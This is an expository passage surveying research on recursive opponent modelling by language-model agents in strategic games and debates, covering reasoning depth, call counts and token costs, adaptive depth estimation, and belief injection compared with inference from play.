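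*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level. This reduces the number of beliefs the agent has to track, but not the number of plans it has to compare.

The 2005 paper uses a small game with a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, -100 for finding the tiger, and -1 for listening for a growl, which gives an unreliable clue. If either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is.

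Suppose the growls have made an agent 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, but there is a 30% chance that the other agent has opened a door since. The probability that the tiger is now on the left is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.83. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected payoff of about −9, so listening again, with a payoff of −1, is much better. An agent that relied only on the most likely prediction would assume the other agent had opened nothing, and would open the right-hand door.

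The shortcut causes similar problems in the debate. Suppose the simulated utilitarian appeals to the number of lives saved, but there is a 40% chance that the real one will attack the idea of duty instead. The Kantian might do best with an argument that stands up fairly well to both replies, but its prompt includes only one of them. It also has no particular reason to ask a question first, because the prompt doesn't indicate that the prediction is uncertain. If the prediction is wrong, the harness has no probabilities to revise, so it can only add the new turn to the record and leave the next model call to interpret it.

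Zhang and colleagues argue that a growing record of an opponent's moves can be enough for a language model to predict the opponent. They treat the model's prediction as a form of Bayesian inference, which averages over the strategies the opponent might have and gives more weight to those that fit its past moves. As the record grows, the prediction should converge on the opponent's true strategy. This assumes the opponent has one fixed strategy, so it doesn't cover an opponent that learns from the agent. Even against a fixed opponent, a ten-turn debate may end long before the prediction converges.

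A builder could recover some of the lost information by running the same simulation ten times and putting the spread of replies into the prompt, for example "appeals to numbers in seven, attacks duty in three". This takes ten times as many simulation calls. The spread would reflect the model's randomness as well as real uncertainty about the opponent, so it would be risky to treat the counts as true probabilities.

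### Recursion inside one chain of thought

A chain of thought is text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. Such a model can reason from the utilitarian's side, return to the Kantian's, and repeat the cycle within a single call, without a harness to direct each step.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they specified the opponent's reasoning depth, most models could work out the best response even at fairly deep levels. Errors in the guessing game were largely arithmetic. When the models chose their own depth, most stopped after three or four steps, although they could go further.

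Some models reasoned past the step they finally chose, then went back to it. In a guessing game with numbers from 1,250 to 8,761 and a multiplier of 0.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked down to 3,285, the fourth step, then returned to 3,650, the third, because it estimated that most players would take between one and three steps. With its reasoning mode on, this model did this in 37% of runs, compared with 21% for o3 and 1.4% for R1. A harness with a fixed level does not estimate how many steps the other players will take.

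The guessing game can overstate a model's ability to reason recursively, since the model can reach the fifth step by multiplying by 0.8 five times without considering what anyone believes. Zhang and Sarkar designed a game that blocks this shortcut. Five players sit in a ring and each picks a number from 1 to 20. A player gets a large bonus for choosing exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and a small one for choosing exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. If everyone starts at 20, the successive best responses are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12 and so on, so continuing the early pattern of subtracting 3 gives wrong answers.

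In one study, four recent models were told how deeply their opponents reasoned and asked to respond at depths up to 10. In the ring game, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro gave the right number in about 86% of trials and Gemma 4 in 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 41% but came within one step in 98%. Nearly all of its individual best responses were correct, but it took too few of them. The errors began at about the point where the prompts switched from describing the opponent's sophistication to giving the opponent's level as a number. Sonnet may have counted the levels differently, as researchers also do.

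### When the model stops simulating

Reasoning models sometimes look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another, instead of continuing the recursion. In the guessing game, repeated best responses lead towards an equilibrium at the bottom of the range, and a model can choose it without working through each step. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that the description of the other players affected whether models did this. Against humans, the models typically chose depths between 2 and 4. When the prompt described the other players as copies of the model itself, all eight models typically went straight to the equilibrium.

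Their money request game gives a clearer case because its best responses form a cycle. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, and the best response to 11 is 20. In equilibrium, each player picks at random from 15 to 20, with probabilities that rise from 5% for 20 to 25% each for 16 and 15. Every number in that range then earns 20 shekels on average.

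None of the models followed the cycle round. Some looked for the equilibrium, while others skipped the recursion and picked a number that stood out, such as the top or bottom of the range. Even the models that found the equilibrium did not randomise their choices as the equilibrium requires. In one answer, o3-mini correctly worked out that all the numbers from 15 to 20 earn the same, then chose 15 because it was the lowest. An opponent that predicted this choice could ask for 14 and collect 34 shekels. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made little difference. It would be safer to have the model state the probabilities and ordinary code in the harness draw the number.

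A mention of Nash equilibrium in a model's chain of thought is also poor evidence that the model is playing it. DeepSeek V3 mentioned Nash in 466 of 500 answers, but in 363 of those it chose a number outside the equilibrium range. The reasoning model R1 mentioned Nash in 345 answers and chose outside the range in only 13.

Reasoning well about one move doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from the previous ones. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), Qwen 2.5 models played ten rounds of a game in which four players pay into a shared pot. People pay in less as the rounds go by, but the models' payments stayed flat or rose at every model size. They didn't drop in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. These are older models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models.

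It isn't clear how much separate calls still add for newer models. A second study, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), compared agents that predicted the opponent and then decided in a separate step with agents that did everything in one step. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra step had no significant effect on how closely the agents matched the depth of human reasoning. Because the study measured resemblance to people, the extra step could still help agents win.

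Separate calls let the builder control what the simulated opponent knows. In a single chain of thought, the Kantian's private instructions are in the prompt while the model predicts the utilitarian, so the prediction may draw on plans the real utilitarian cannot know. A fresh call that contains only the public transcript prevents this.

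## The cost of recursive simulation and the depth to choose

Each simulated player in a recursive simulation needs at least one separate model call. The total number of calls depends on the number of agents, the depth, and whether the harness reuses results.

### Counting the calls

Let N be the number of agents and C(d) the number of calls behind one decision at depth d. At depth 0 that is a single call, and each further layer repeats the whole procedure for the N − 1 other agents before the final call:

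C(0) = 1

C(d) = 1 + (N − 1) × C(d − 1)

With five agents this gives 1, 5, 21 and 85 calls at depths 0 to 3.

Many of these calls are duplicates. Suppose Alex plays the guessing game at depth 2 against Bob, Cindy, David and Eric. The harness needs David's depth-0 move three times, to predict Bob, Cindy and Eric. The prompt is identical each time, because it contains only the current situation and David's public record. If the harness saves each answer, the 16 calls at depth 0 fall to five, one per player, and the total falls from 21 to 10. With three or more agents, each further layer adds N calls, so the total is N × d at any depth d above 0. Two agents need d + 1 calls whether or not answers are saved, because their simulation is a single chain with nothing to reuse.

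| Calls per decision | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Five agents, no reuse | 1 | 5 | 21 | 85 |
| Five agents, with reuse | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

With reuse, if the model misjudges David once, the error spreads to every prediction that depends on David, whereas separate calls would probably vary. Reuse also assumes that everyone has the same information about David. In a negotiation with private messages, Bob and Cindy may expect different things of David, so the harness would have to simulate David separately for each of them.

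Zhang and colleagues write that the token use of K-Level Reasoning grows linearly with the number of simulated opponents and the number of rounds. That fits depth 1, which they used in their main experiments, where each extra opponent adds one call. It doesn't hold at depth 2, because their algorithm reuses nothing. Going from five players to ten at that depth would raise the count from 21 calls to 91. The number of calls grows linearly with the rounds, but tokens grow faster if every prompt repeats the full record of play.

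The calls also multiply if the agent is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. In the Recursive Modeling Method, an older technique that Albrecht and Stone describe, the agent predicts the opponent's action under each possible model of the opponent. With two agents and three possible models at every layer, depth 2 takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 calls instead of three. Albrecht and Stone also describe how Vidal and Durfee reduce the number of calls by pruning branches that are unlikely to change the final choice. The guessing game has many such branches, because one player's number moves the target by only 0.16 for each point it changes. Simulating Eric's reasoning in detail will therefore seldom alter what Alex should name.

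Delay grows more slowly than the number of calls, because calls in the same layer can run at the same time. At depth d, the agent waits for d + 1 calls in sequence, however many opponents it has. ToMA's single extra call took about 4.5 seconds, so a depth-2 simulation might add around nine seconds to a turn on similar hardware.

### Tokens and prices

Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens each method used in a ten-round, five-player guessing game. The last column gives their cost at Claude Fable 5.2's current rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The dollar figures are approximate because newer models divide text into tokens differently.

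| Method | Input (thousands) | Output (thousands) | Total (thousands) | Rounds won | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 14.8 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 0.16 | $0.12 |
| Predict opponents, then decide, in one call | 30.8 | 1.3 | 32.1 | 0.40 | $0.30 |
| K-Level Reasoning, depth 1 | 123.4 | 1.6 | 124.9 | 0.65 | $1.05 |
| Self-refinement | 145.5 | 6.9 | 152.4 | 0.37 | $1.44 |

In self-refinement, an extra call comments on the agent's draft answer before the agent decides. Self-refinement used more tokens than K-Level Reasoning and won far fewer rounds, which is good evidence that K-Level Reasoning doesn't win merely by using more computation. In the auction, self-refinement also used more tokens per game (133.8 thousand, compared with 91.6 thousand for K-Level Reasoning), and the agents with K-Level Reasoning survived longer.

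Almost 99% of the tokens in K-Level Reasoning were input, mostly rules and records that the model processed repeatedly. Prompt caching makes this repetition much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, a fortieth of the normal rate. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the same input and output prices for OpenAI's strongest model, but lists $0.40 per million tokens for reading cached text and $10 per million for storing it for 30 minutes. If 90% of the input came from the cache and the harness stored the other 10%, the $1.05 game would cost about $0.23 on that model.

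Savings this large depend on the order of the prompt's contents. The guessing-game prompt opens with "You are Alex", so if the simulated Bob's prompt opens with Bob's name, the two share almost no opening text. A builder can fix this by putting the rules and the public record first, and the player's name and the predictions last.

Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, and reasoning models produce far more of it than GPT-4 did in these experiments. OpenAI's price list has no separate rate for reasoning tokens, and providers usually charge for them as output. TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn reasoning off. Some models let the builder choose how much reasoning to pay for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for that model, from low to max, so a harness could use a low setting for simulated opponents and a higher one for the final decision.

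Suppose the Kantian in the trolley debate speaks ten times, with an average of 4,000 input tokens per call and 400 tokens per answer. A 200-word profile adds roughly 270 tokens to each call, or about two cents over the whole debate. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices without caching, the debate costs $0.50 with the profile and $1.44 with a depth-2 simulation, which needs three calls per turn. If each call also generates 2,000 reasoning tokens, the costs rise to $1.30 and $3.84, with reasoning accounting for more than 60% of each. The $2.54 difference is trivial for someone negotiating the price of a car, but a tutoring service that runs 10,000 debates would spend an extra $25,400, enough to pay a philosopher for many hours of writing profiles.

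A builder can also save money by simulating with a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 with K-Level Reasoning won 29% of guessing-game rounds against GPT-4 opponents, while GPT-4 with a plain prompt won 18%. The method helped weaker models less, though. Against simple programs, it raised GPT-4's win rate from 26% to 65%, GPT-3.5's from 18% to 35%, and LLaMA 7B's from 13% to 18%. At OpenAI's current list prices, GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, so 21 calls to Luna cost about a fifth as much as one similar call to Astra. A builder would have to test whether Luna can simulate a strong opponent well enough.

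### What another layer buys

Zhang and colleagues compared their levels K=2 and K=3 (depths 1 and 2) in both of their games. The player faced four opponents that used either a plain prompt or K-Level Reasoning at depth 1.

| Player's method | Guessing game: rounds won against plain prompt | Guessing game: rounds won against depth 1 | Auction: days survived against plain prompt | Auction: days survived against depth 1 |
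|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.43 | 0.04 | 5.90 | 4.10 |
| Depth 1 (K=2) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 9.40 | 6.80 |
| Depth 2 (K=3) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 9.40 | 8.30 |

As the theory predicts, the second layer helped only against opponents that were themselves simulating others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best depth is one level more than the opponent's, and that going two levels deeper than the opponent risks "over-anticipation".

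The guessing-game differences are too small to support strong conclusions, however. Each win rate comes from ten games of ten rounds, so 0.77 and 0.82 differ by five rounds in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The gain from 0.52 to 0.60 could also be chance. But the first layer nearly doubled the win rate against plain prompts and raised it from 0.04 to 0.52 against depth-1 opponents. The first layer increases the harness's calls from one to five, and the second increases them to 21, or to 10 with reuse. On this evidence, the first layer improves the win rate much more per added call.

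A player can also reason too deeply in the guessing game and still win, since 32 and 40 both beat four players who name 50. In hide-and-seek, where the depth-3 seeker loses to the depth-0 hider, one layer too many can turn a certain win into a certain loss.

Albrecht and Stone report that older work by de Weerd and colleagues also found no significant benefit from depths beyond 2, when agents without language models played each other in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in negotiation. They describe a model by Camerer and colleagues that fits human play best when it assumes that people reason 1.5 steps deep on average. Each player in that model expects the others to be a mixture of all the shallower depths, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution, rather than all exactly one step behind.

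With an average depth of 1.5, the distribution puts 22% of people at depth 0, 33% at depth 1 and 25% at depth 2. A depth-2 player considers only the two shallower groups, so they expect 40% of the others to name 50 and 60% to name 40. The average of those numbers is 44, so the player names 0.8 times that, or about 35. A depth-3 player who reasons the same way names 33. Under the simpler rule, where each player assumes everyone else is exactly one step behind, the same two players name 32 and 26. So if opponents vary in depth, a third layer hardly changes the answer. A harness could produce such a mixture by putting the predictions from both shallower layers into the final prompt, with a rough probability for each.

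More depth can also make both sides worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Zhang and colleagues had pairs of agents play it at various levels. Pairs at K=1 cooperated in all ten trials, and pairs at K=3 betrayed each other in all ten. They correctly present this as progress towards the Nash equilibrium, but anyone who deploys both agents would prefer the K=1 pair. It is odd that the level mattered so much, because in a single round betrayal is the better choice whatever the other player does, so a prediction adds no useful information. The extra calls may have made GPT-4 treat the game as a contest.

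### When two agents' depths don't fit together

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the depth of recursive simulation determined whether agents scored the maximum or zero. In each of 15 rounds, two agents choose A or B simultaneously, without communicating. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and none if they match, so the maximum score is 75 each. Each agent sees only its partner's choice from the previous round, and every game starts as if both had just made the same choice.

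Suppose both have just chosen A. The agents then reason as follows:

| Depth | What the agent expects | Its move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing new; it reacts to the partner's last choice, A | Switches to B |
| 1 | The partner will switch to B | Stays with A |
| 2 | The partner will stay with A | Switches to B |

To score, one agent has to switch while the other stays. Two depth-1 agents both stay, each waiting for the other to move, so they match forever. Two depth-0 agents both switch, match again on B, and then both switch back. A depth-0 agent and a depth-1 agent score immediately and then have no reason to change.

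Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with Llama 3.3 70B. Pairs whose depths differed by exactly one scored 75 in every game, and all other pairs scored 0 every time. They call the successful pairs "aligned", so two agents at the same depth count as misaligned. When the agents could see a running count of all their partner's past choices, the aligned pairs still scored 75 and the rest averaged between 0 and 22.

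The result held in tasks with more realistic movement. In two games where agents had to cross a small grid without blocking each other, aligned pairs needed six to eight steps on average, while misaligned pairs averaged 23 to 30, with a limit of 30. In a version of Overcooked, aligned pairs delivered a soup in 44 to 51 steps, while misaligned pairs averaged 84 to 100, with a limit of 100.

The matrix game has the same defect as hide-and-seek, since depths 0 and 2 produce the same move. Its perfect scores therefore show that the partners need complementary moves, but they are weak evidence of how well either partner understands the other. The agents also couldn't talk to each other. Agents that bargain or debate usually can, and a single message such as "I'll take A" would solve the problem without any theory of mind.

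Mu and colleagues tested the limits of their finding by adding a third option and raising the temperature to 0.9. With three options, whatever one agent chooses, the other has two ways to choose differently. Misaligned pairs now averaged between 41 and 66 points in the one-round-memory version. Aligned pairs no longer always scored higher. A depth-1 first player and a depth-2 second player averaged 46.5, lower than four of the five misaligned pairings. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear which mattered more, but matching depths seems to matter most when there are few good moves and the agents play predictably.

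### Learning the other agent's depth during play

A builder rarely knows an unfamiliar partner's depth in advance, so Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent estimates it during play. Each round, the agent predicts what a partner at depth 0, 1 or 2 would do, picks one of the three predictions, and responds to it. It then sees what the partner did and marks each depth's prediction right or wrong.

One way of choosing among the candidates is an algorithm called Hedge. Every candidate k starts with a weight w(k) of 1, and after each round the agent updates it:

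w(k) ← w(k) × exp(−η × loss(k))

The loss is 0 if the candidate's prediction was right and 1 if it was wrong. The learning rate η controls how quickly wrong predictions reduce a candidate's weight. Mu and colleagues set it to 1, so each wrong prediction multiplies the weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The agent divides each weight by the total to get a probability, then draws a candidate at random with those probabilities.

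Suppose the partner is at depth 1 and only the depth-1 candidate predicts it correctly:

| Rounds played | Weight of the right candidate | Weight of each wrong candidate | Probability of choosing the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

These probabilities explain the agent's score in the matrix game. It has a one-in-three chance of succeeding in the first round. If it fails, its chance rises to 0.58, and if it fails again, to 0.79. On average it loses about one round before it succeeds, which should leave it with roughly 70 points, in line with the 70 that Mu and colleagues measured. Once it succeeds, all three candidates correctly predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so the weights stop changing. Against a partner at depth 0 or 2, two of the candidates are right from the start. The agent never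 finds out which of them is correct, but it can succeed without knowing.

The researchers also tested a simpler algorithm, follow-the-leader, which always uses the candidate with the fewest mistakes so far. It did slightly better than Hedge against most partners with a fixed depth, because it never picks a candidate that is already behind. But two follow-the-leader agents scored 0 when paired with each other, while two Hedge agents averaged 68.

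The rule causes the failure. At the start, no candidate has made a mistake, so both agents use the first on the list, depth 0. Each expects the other to switch, so both stay. Only the depth-1 candidate predicted this, so both agents adopt it, expect the other to stay again, and switch. All three candidates now have one mistake each, so both agents return to depth 0 and repeat the cycle until the game ends. Two Hedge agents escape the cycle because they draw at random, so eventually one stays while the other switches. The failure matters to anyone whose agent might meet a copy of itself, which is likely for a popular product.

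An adaptive agent needs one, two and three calls to predict its partner at the three depths, and another to make its own decision, for a total of seven, or six with reuse. In a debate, the harness would also need a way to decide which prediction was right, since the utilitarian will never use exactly the predicted words. It could ask a model whether the actual argument matches the predicted one, but this would add more calls and a new source of error. If all three predictions are the same, for example that the utilitarian will count lives again, the agent learns nothing about the utilitarian's depth from that turn.

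### Models that adjust their own depth

A reasoning model may be able to make this adjustment without help. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek chat model play rock-paper-scissors against programs at depths 0, 1 and 2, for 40 rounds per program. They replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z for the language models, which otherwise tend to favour certain moves.

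GPT-5 scored highest against every program and was the only player whose score rose as the programs got deeper. People's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how deeply each player was reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 usually played one level above its opponent at all three depths. People and DeepSeek did so against the depth-0 program and partly against the depth-1 program, but not against the depth-2 program.

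The estimates of depth warrant more caution than the scores. Sohail and colleagues had to exclude the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model gave no clear result. A different model, without this round-by-round adjustment, fitted GPT-5's choices better once they penalised complexity. The comparison with people is also uneven, since people had three seconds per move and no written record, while the language models could see the last ten rounds. Still, GPT-5 is from August 2025, and current models are much stronger. For a simple repeated game, it seems sensible to test a reasoning model with the record of play before building a harness that sets the depth.

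Sohail and colleagues also tested whether models do better when asked for a prediction before they choose. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to check. The language models played the employee against a program that accounted for how its own moves influenced the employee. Asking for a prediction raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 cents a round, DeepSeek's from 18.0 to 25.1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4.

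Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did significantly worse, so better predictions are unlikely to explain all of this benefit. The models also played less rigidly. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds, which made it very easy to predict. When it had to make a prediction first, it worked in about 40%, and varying its moves probably produced part of the benefit. In rock-paper-scissors, the same request made no significant difference to DeepSeek's overall score, although its score declined less against deeper opponents.

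Asking for more layers of simulation can have opposite effects on different models. In *TradeCraft*, two agents barter for materials, and each tries to be the first to make a secret item. The researchers had one agent rate how useful each item was to itself. A second condition added how useful the item was to the opponent, and a third added how useful the opponent thought it was to the agent. They didn't tell the agent how to use the ratings. As the layers increased, GPT-4o and o3 offered less in return for what they requested, while o4-mini and GPT-5 made fairer offers. With all three sets of ratings, GPT-4o's decisions to accept a trade seemed to depend more on whether the opponent would think it had gained than on whether it had. The researchers played each of 20 starting positions once per condition and didn't report who won, so it is unclear which models benefited. The results suggest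 that builders should repeat any test of depth after changing the underlying model.

### Whether to model the other agent at all

All of this assumes that modelling the opponent is useful. Wagner and colleagues distinguish three ways to go wrong. An agent can model the other's mind unnecessarily, fail to model it deeply enough or at all when it needs to, or choose a suitable depth and then reason badly. To show that existing tests mostly measure the third, they took questions from two demanding benchmarks and asked models how many layers of belief each required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, so the questions evidently reveal the required depth, which an opponent's opening offer does not.

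A rough check is often enough to decide whether to simulate further. The harness can ask the model for its best move under each of a few plausible predictions. If the answer is always the same, a more careful simulation won't change it. For example, a Kantian who has just been asked to define a duty should define it, whatever the utilitarian plans to say next. If the best moves differ, a more careful simulation is worthwhile only if the gain from predicting correctly justifies the extra calls and delay. Wagner and colleagues note that people manage with very shallow modelling in cooperative tasks because they can rely on shared norms.

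*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) suggests that the difficulty of recursive reasoning may be a reason to use simple assumptions, such as that everybody is selfish or that everybody is altruistic. A one-line opponent profile is one such assumption. The paper also describes experiments by Hedden and Zhang in which people began with a short-sighted "default model" of the other player and adjusted it as evidence came in. A harness can likewise start with a short profile or a single predicted move, and add a second layer only once the opponent's play suggests that it is anticipating the agent, for instance when the utilitarian answers an objection that the Kantian hasn't raised yet.

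## Being told about an opponent compared with inferring it from play

Researchers can compare a written profile fairly with inference from play only if they can look up the opponent's beliefs, which rules out people and other language models as opponents. Xie and colleagues therefore used programs as the opponents in their hide-and-seek game.

### GPT-5.4 with correct and incorrect beliefs

Before each round, the researchers can read two numbers from a program: its belief b, which is the probability it assigns to the agent going left, and q, the probability that the program itself will go left. If b is 0.7, a seeking program will probably go left and a hiding one will probably go right. Telling the agent b is a minimal form of belief injection, like a one-line profile that reads "this opponent thinks there is a 70% chance that you will go left".

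GPT-5.4 received the records of six ten-round matches, one for each combination of role and program (ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2). Leaving out the first round of each match gave 54 decisions. Each prompt contained the moves so far and a value for b, and the model had to forecast the program's move and choose its own. The value was the model's own estimate in one condition, the program's true belief in another, and a true belief from a different match in the shuffled control.

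GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimates and in 52 (96.3%) with the true beliefs. Its forecast error (the average squared gap between the predicted and true values of q) fell from 0.043 to 0.015, which means its typical miss fell from about 21 percentage points to about 12.

Xie and colleagues also calculated how much expected payoff the model lost by not always choosing the best action. The true belief reduced this loss by 0.19 points a round compared with the model's own estimate, and by 0.30 compared with a shuffled belief. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. The benefit therefore came from the belief's content, not merely from having a number in the prompt. Shuffled beliefs increased the loss by about 0.11 points a round compared with the model's own estimates, so GPT-5.4 seems to have relied on the number it received even when that number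 was wrong.

Using the belief takes only one step of reasoning, from what the program expects to what it will do. Inferring the belief was much harder. In a separate set of 24 matches, the model estimated the belief, b, from the moves alone, without knowing the program's type or rules. Its error was 0.027, while a constant guess of one half would have had an error of 0.013. The constant was hard to beat because the programs' beliefs were rarely far from one half, but a builder would still have done better to ignore the model's estimates. Asking for b as well as the forecast, q, reduced the forecast error from 0.064 to 0.059, which could be chance.

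The moves contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A predictor trained on other matches against the same programs had a forecast error of 0.019 on the same records, although that training gave it an advantage. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When the prompt included the program's exact rules, GPT-5.4 worked through them round by round and gave q to within 0.001 at 52 of 54 points.

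These samples are small. The 54 decisions come from six matches, and decisions within a match are not independent. The matches were also recordings, so the program could not react to the model's new choices. The gain from true beliefs is large enough to be convincing for this game, but the experiment does not measure how many points an agent would win in live play.

### A smaller model trained to forecast

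The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast q from the moves and a specification of the opponent program, which gave its type, settings and starting values but not its current beliefs or the formulas for updating them. Training reduced the forecast error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. On a fresh set of 540 decisions, the trained model's error was 0.012 with the specification and 0.052 without it, so it lost most of its forecasting ability when it had to infer the opponent from the moves alone.

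More varied training helped when the specification was missing at test time. Two copies of the model continued training on the same examples, but one saw the specification in only half of them. Tested without the specification, that copy had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.049 for the other. It improved against ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse against ToM0. With the specification, the two copies did about equally well. Each result comes from a single training run, but leaving the specification out of some training examples seems sensible if the finished agent will sometimes have to work without it.

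Training a model to choose better moves did not make it a good forecaster. One version of Qwen, trained on examples of the best move, scored higher against ToM2 in both roles, but its forecast error was 0.131 on a test where a constant guess had an error of 0.052. Another version was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Its stated prediction, best reply and final move agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were also worse than a constant guess. A consistent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the underlying opponent model is accurate.

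### Told the depth or shown 30 moves

Zhang and Sarkar compared a stated depth with 30 past actions across four games, including the ring described earlier. The others work as follows:

- In the modified 11–20 game, a version of the money request game, players ask for between 50 and 70. Asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns another 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns another 8.
- In the all-pay auction, two players bid between 0 and 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids.
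- In the Nash demand game, two players each claim between 1 and 20 from a prize of 20. If the claims fit, both receive what they claimed. If not, the player with the lower claim receives 80% of it and the other gets nothing.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer that the researchers scored as correct. The first figure is for models told the depth, and the second is for models shown the least noisy histories of past actions.

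| Accuracy (%), told / shown | Modified 11–20 | Ring | All-pay auction | Nash demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 86.0 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 |

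Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply and unevenly when models must infer the opponent from play. Part of this unevenness probably comes from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar generated each history with a formula that makes actions with higher payoffs more likely without ruling out the others. In the modified 11–20 game, a depth-1 opponent picks 68 about 96% of the time under this formula, so 66, the answer scored as correct, is clearly the best reply.

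In the Nash demand game, under the same formula, a depth-1 opponent claims 19 only 41% of the time and a smaller amount in nearly all other cases. The answer scored as correct is 18, the best response to an opponent that always claims 19. Against the actual mixture of claims, claiming 18 earns 5.9 on average and claiming 15 earns 10.5, so a model that claimed 15 would play better but score zero for accuracy.

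The auction has a milder version of this problem. The best bid against a depth-1 opponent's history is 3, while the scored answer is 2. Consistent with this, 78% to 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the scored answer. In the Nash demand game, no model was within one level more than 6% of the time. The figures below 3% are therefore weak evidence that the models failed to understand their opponents.

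Sonnet did better with a history in the first two games because it tends to stop one step short in its reasoning. The history showed which number the opponent usually chose, so Sonnet only had to work out one best response. A profile that includes the opponent's likely next move therefore leaves less room for error than one that gives only the opponent's depth of reasoning.

The "told" condition combined belief injection with recursive simulation. The prompt supplied the depth, and the model then had to derive the opponent's action by recursion. Three of the four models did this well in every game, which is good evidence that builders can combine the two methods. The experiment doesn't show which method would work better on its own.

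When the models had only the history of play, their chains of thought often didn't mention what the opponent might expect of them. Such reasoning appeared in 6% of Sonnet's trials and 66% of DeepSeek's. Every model was more accurate in the trials where it appeared. DeepSeek's accuracy, for example, was 21% in those trials and 10% in the rest. Such reasoning might help, or clearer histories might prompt it.

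### Stating a belief and acting on it

A correct belief about an opponent helps only if the model uses it when choosing a move. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

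| Accuracy (%) | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

The models correctly answered the first question, that Mary was unaware of the mould, but often predicted that she would report it. Giving the models their own answers to the first question raised accuracy in predicting behaviour to 82.8% for GPT-4o and 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking them to think step by step raised it only to 62.8% and 77.2%, respectively.

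A reminder of this kind injects a belief profile that the model wrote itself. It worked here because the model's first answer was nearly always right. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 estimated the program's beliefs poorly, so putting those estimates in the prompt helped much less than supplying the true beliefs.

In an October 2026 retest, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß found the same gap in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B identified what people knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%, or 63.2% with a reminder. In the original study, the same model scored 88.1% on knowledge and 38.5% on behaviour, so the size of the gap depends on the details of the test. The retest does not show whether the gap persists in frontier models.

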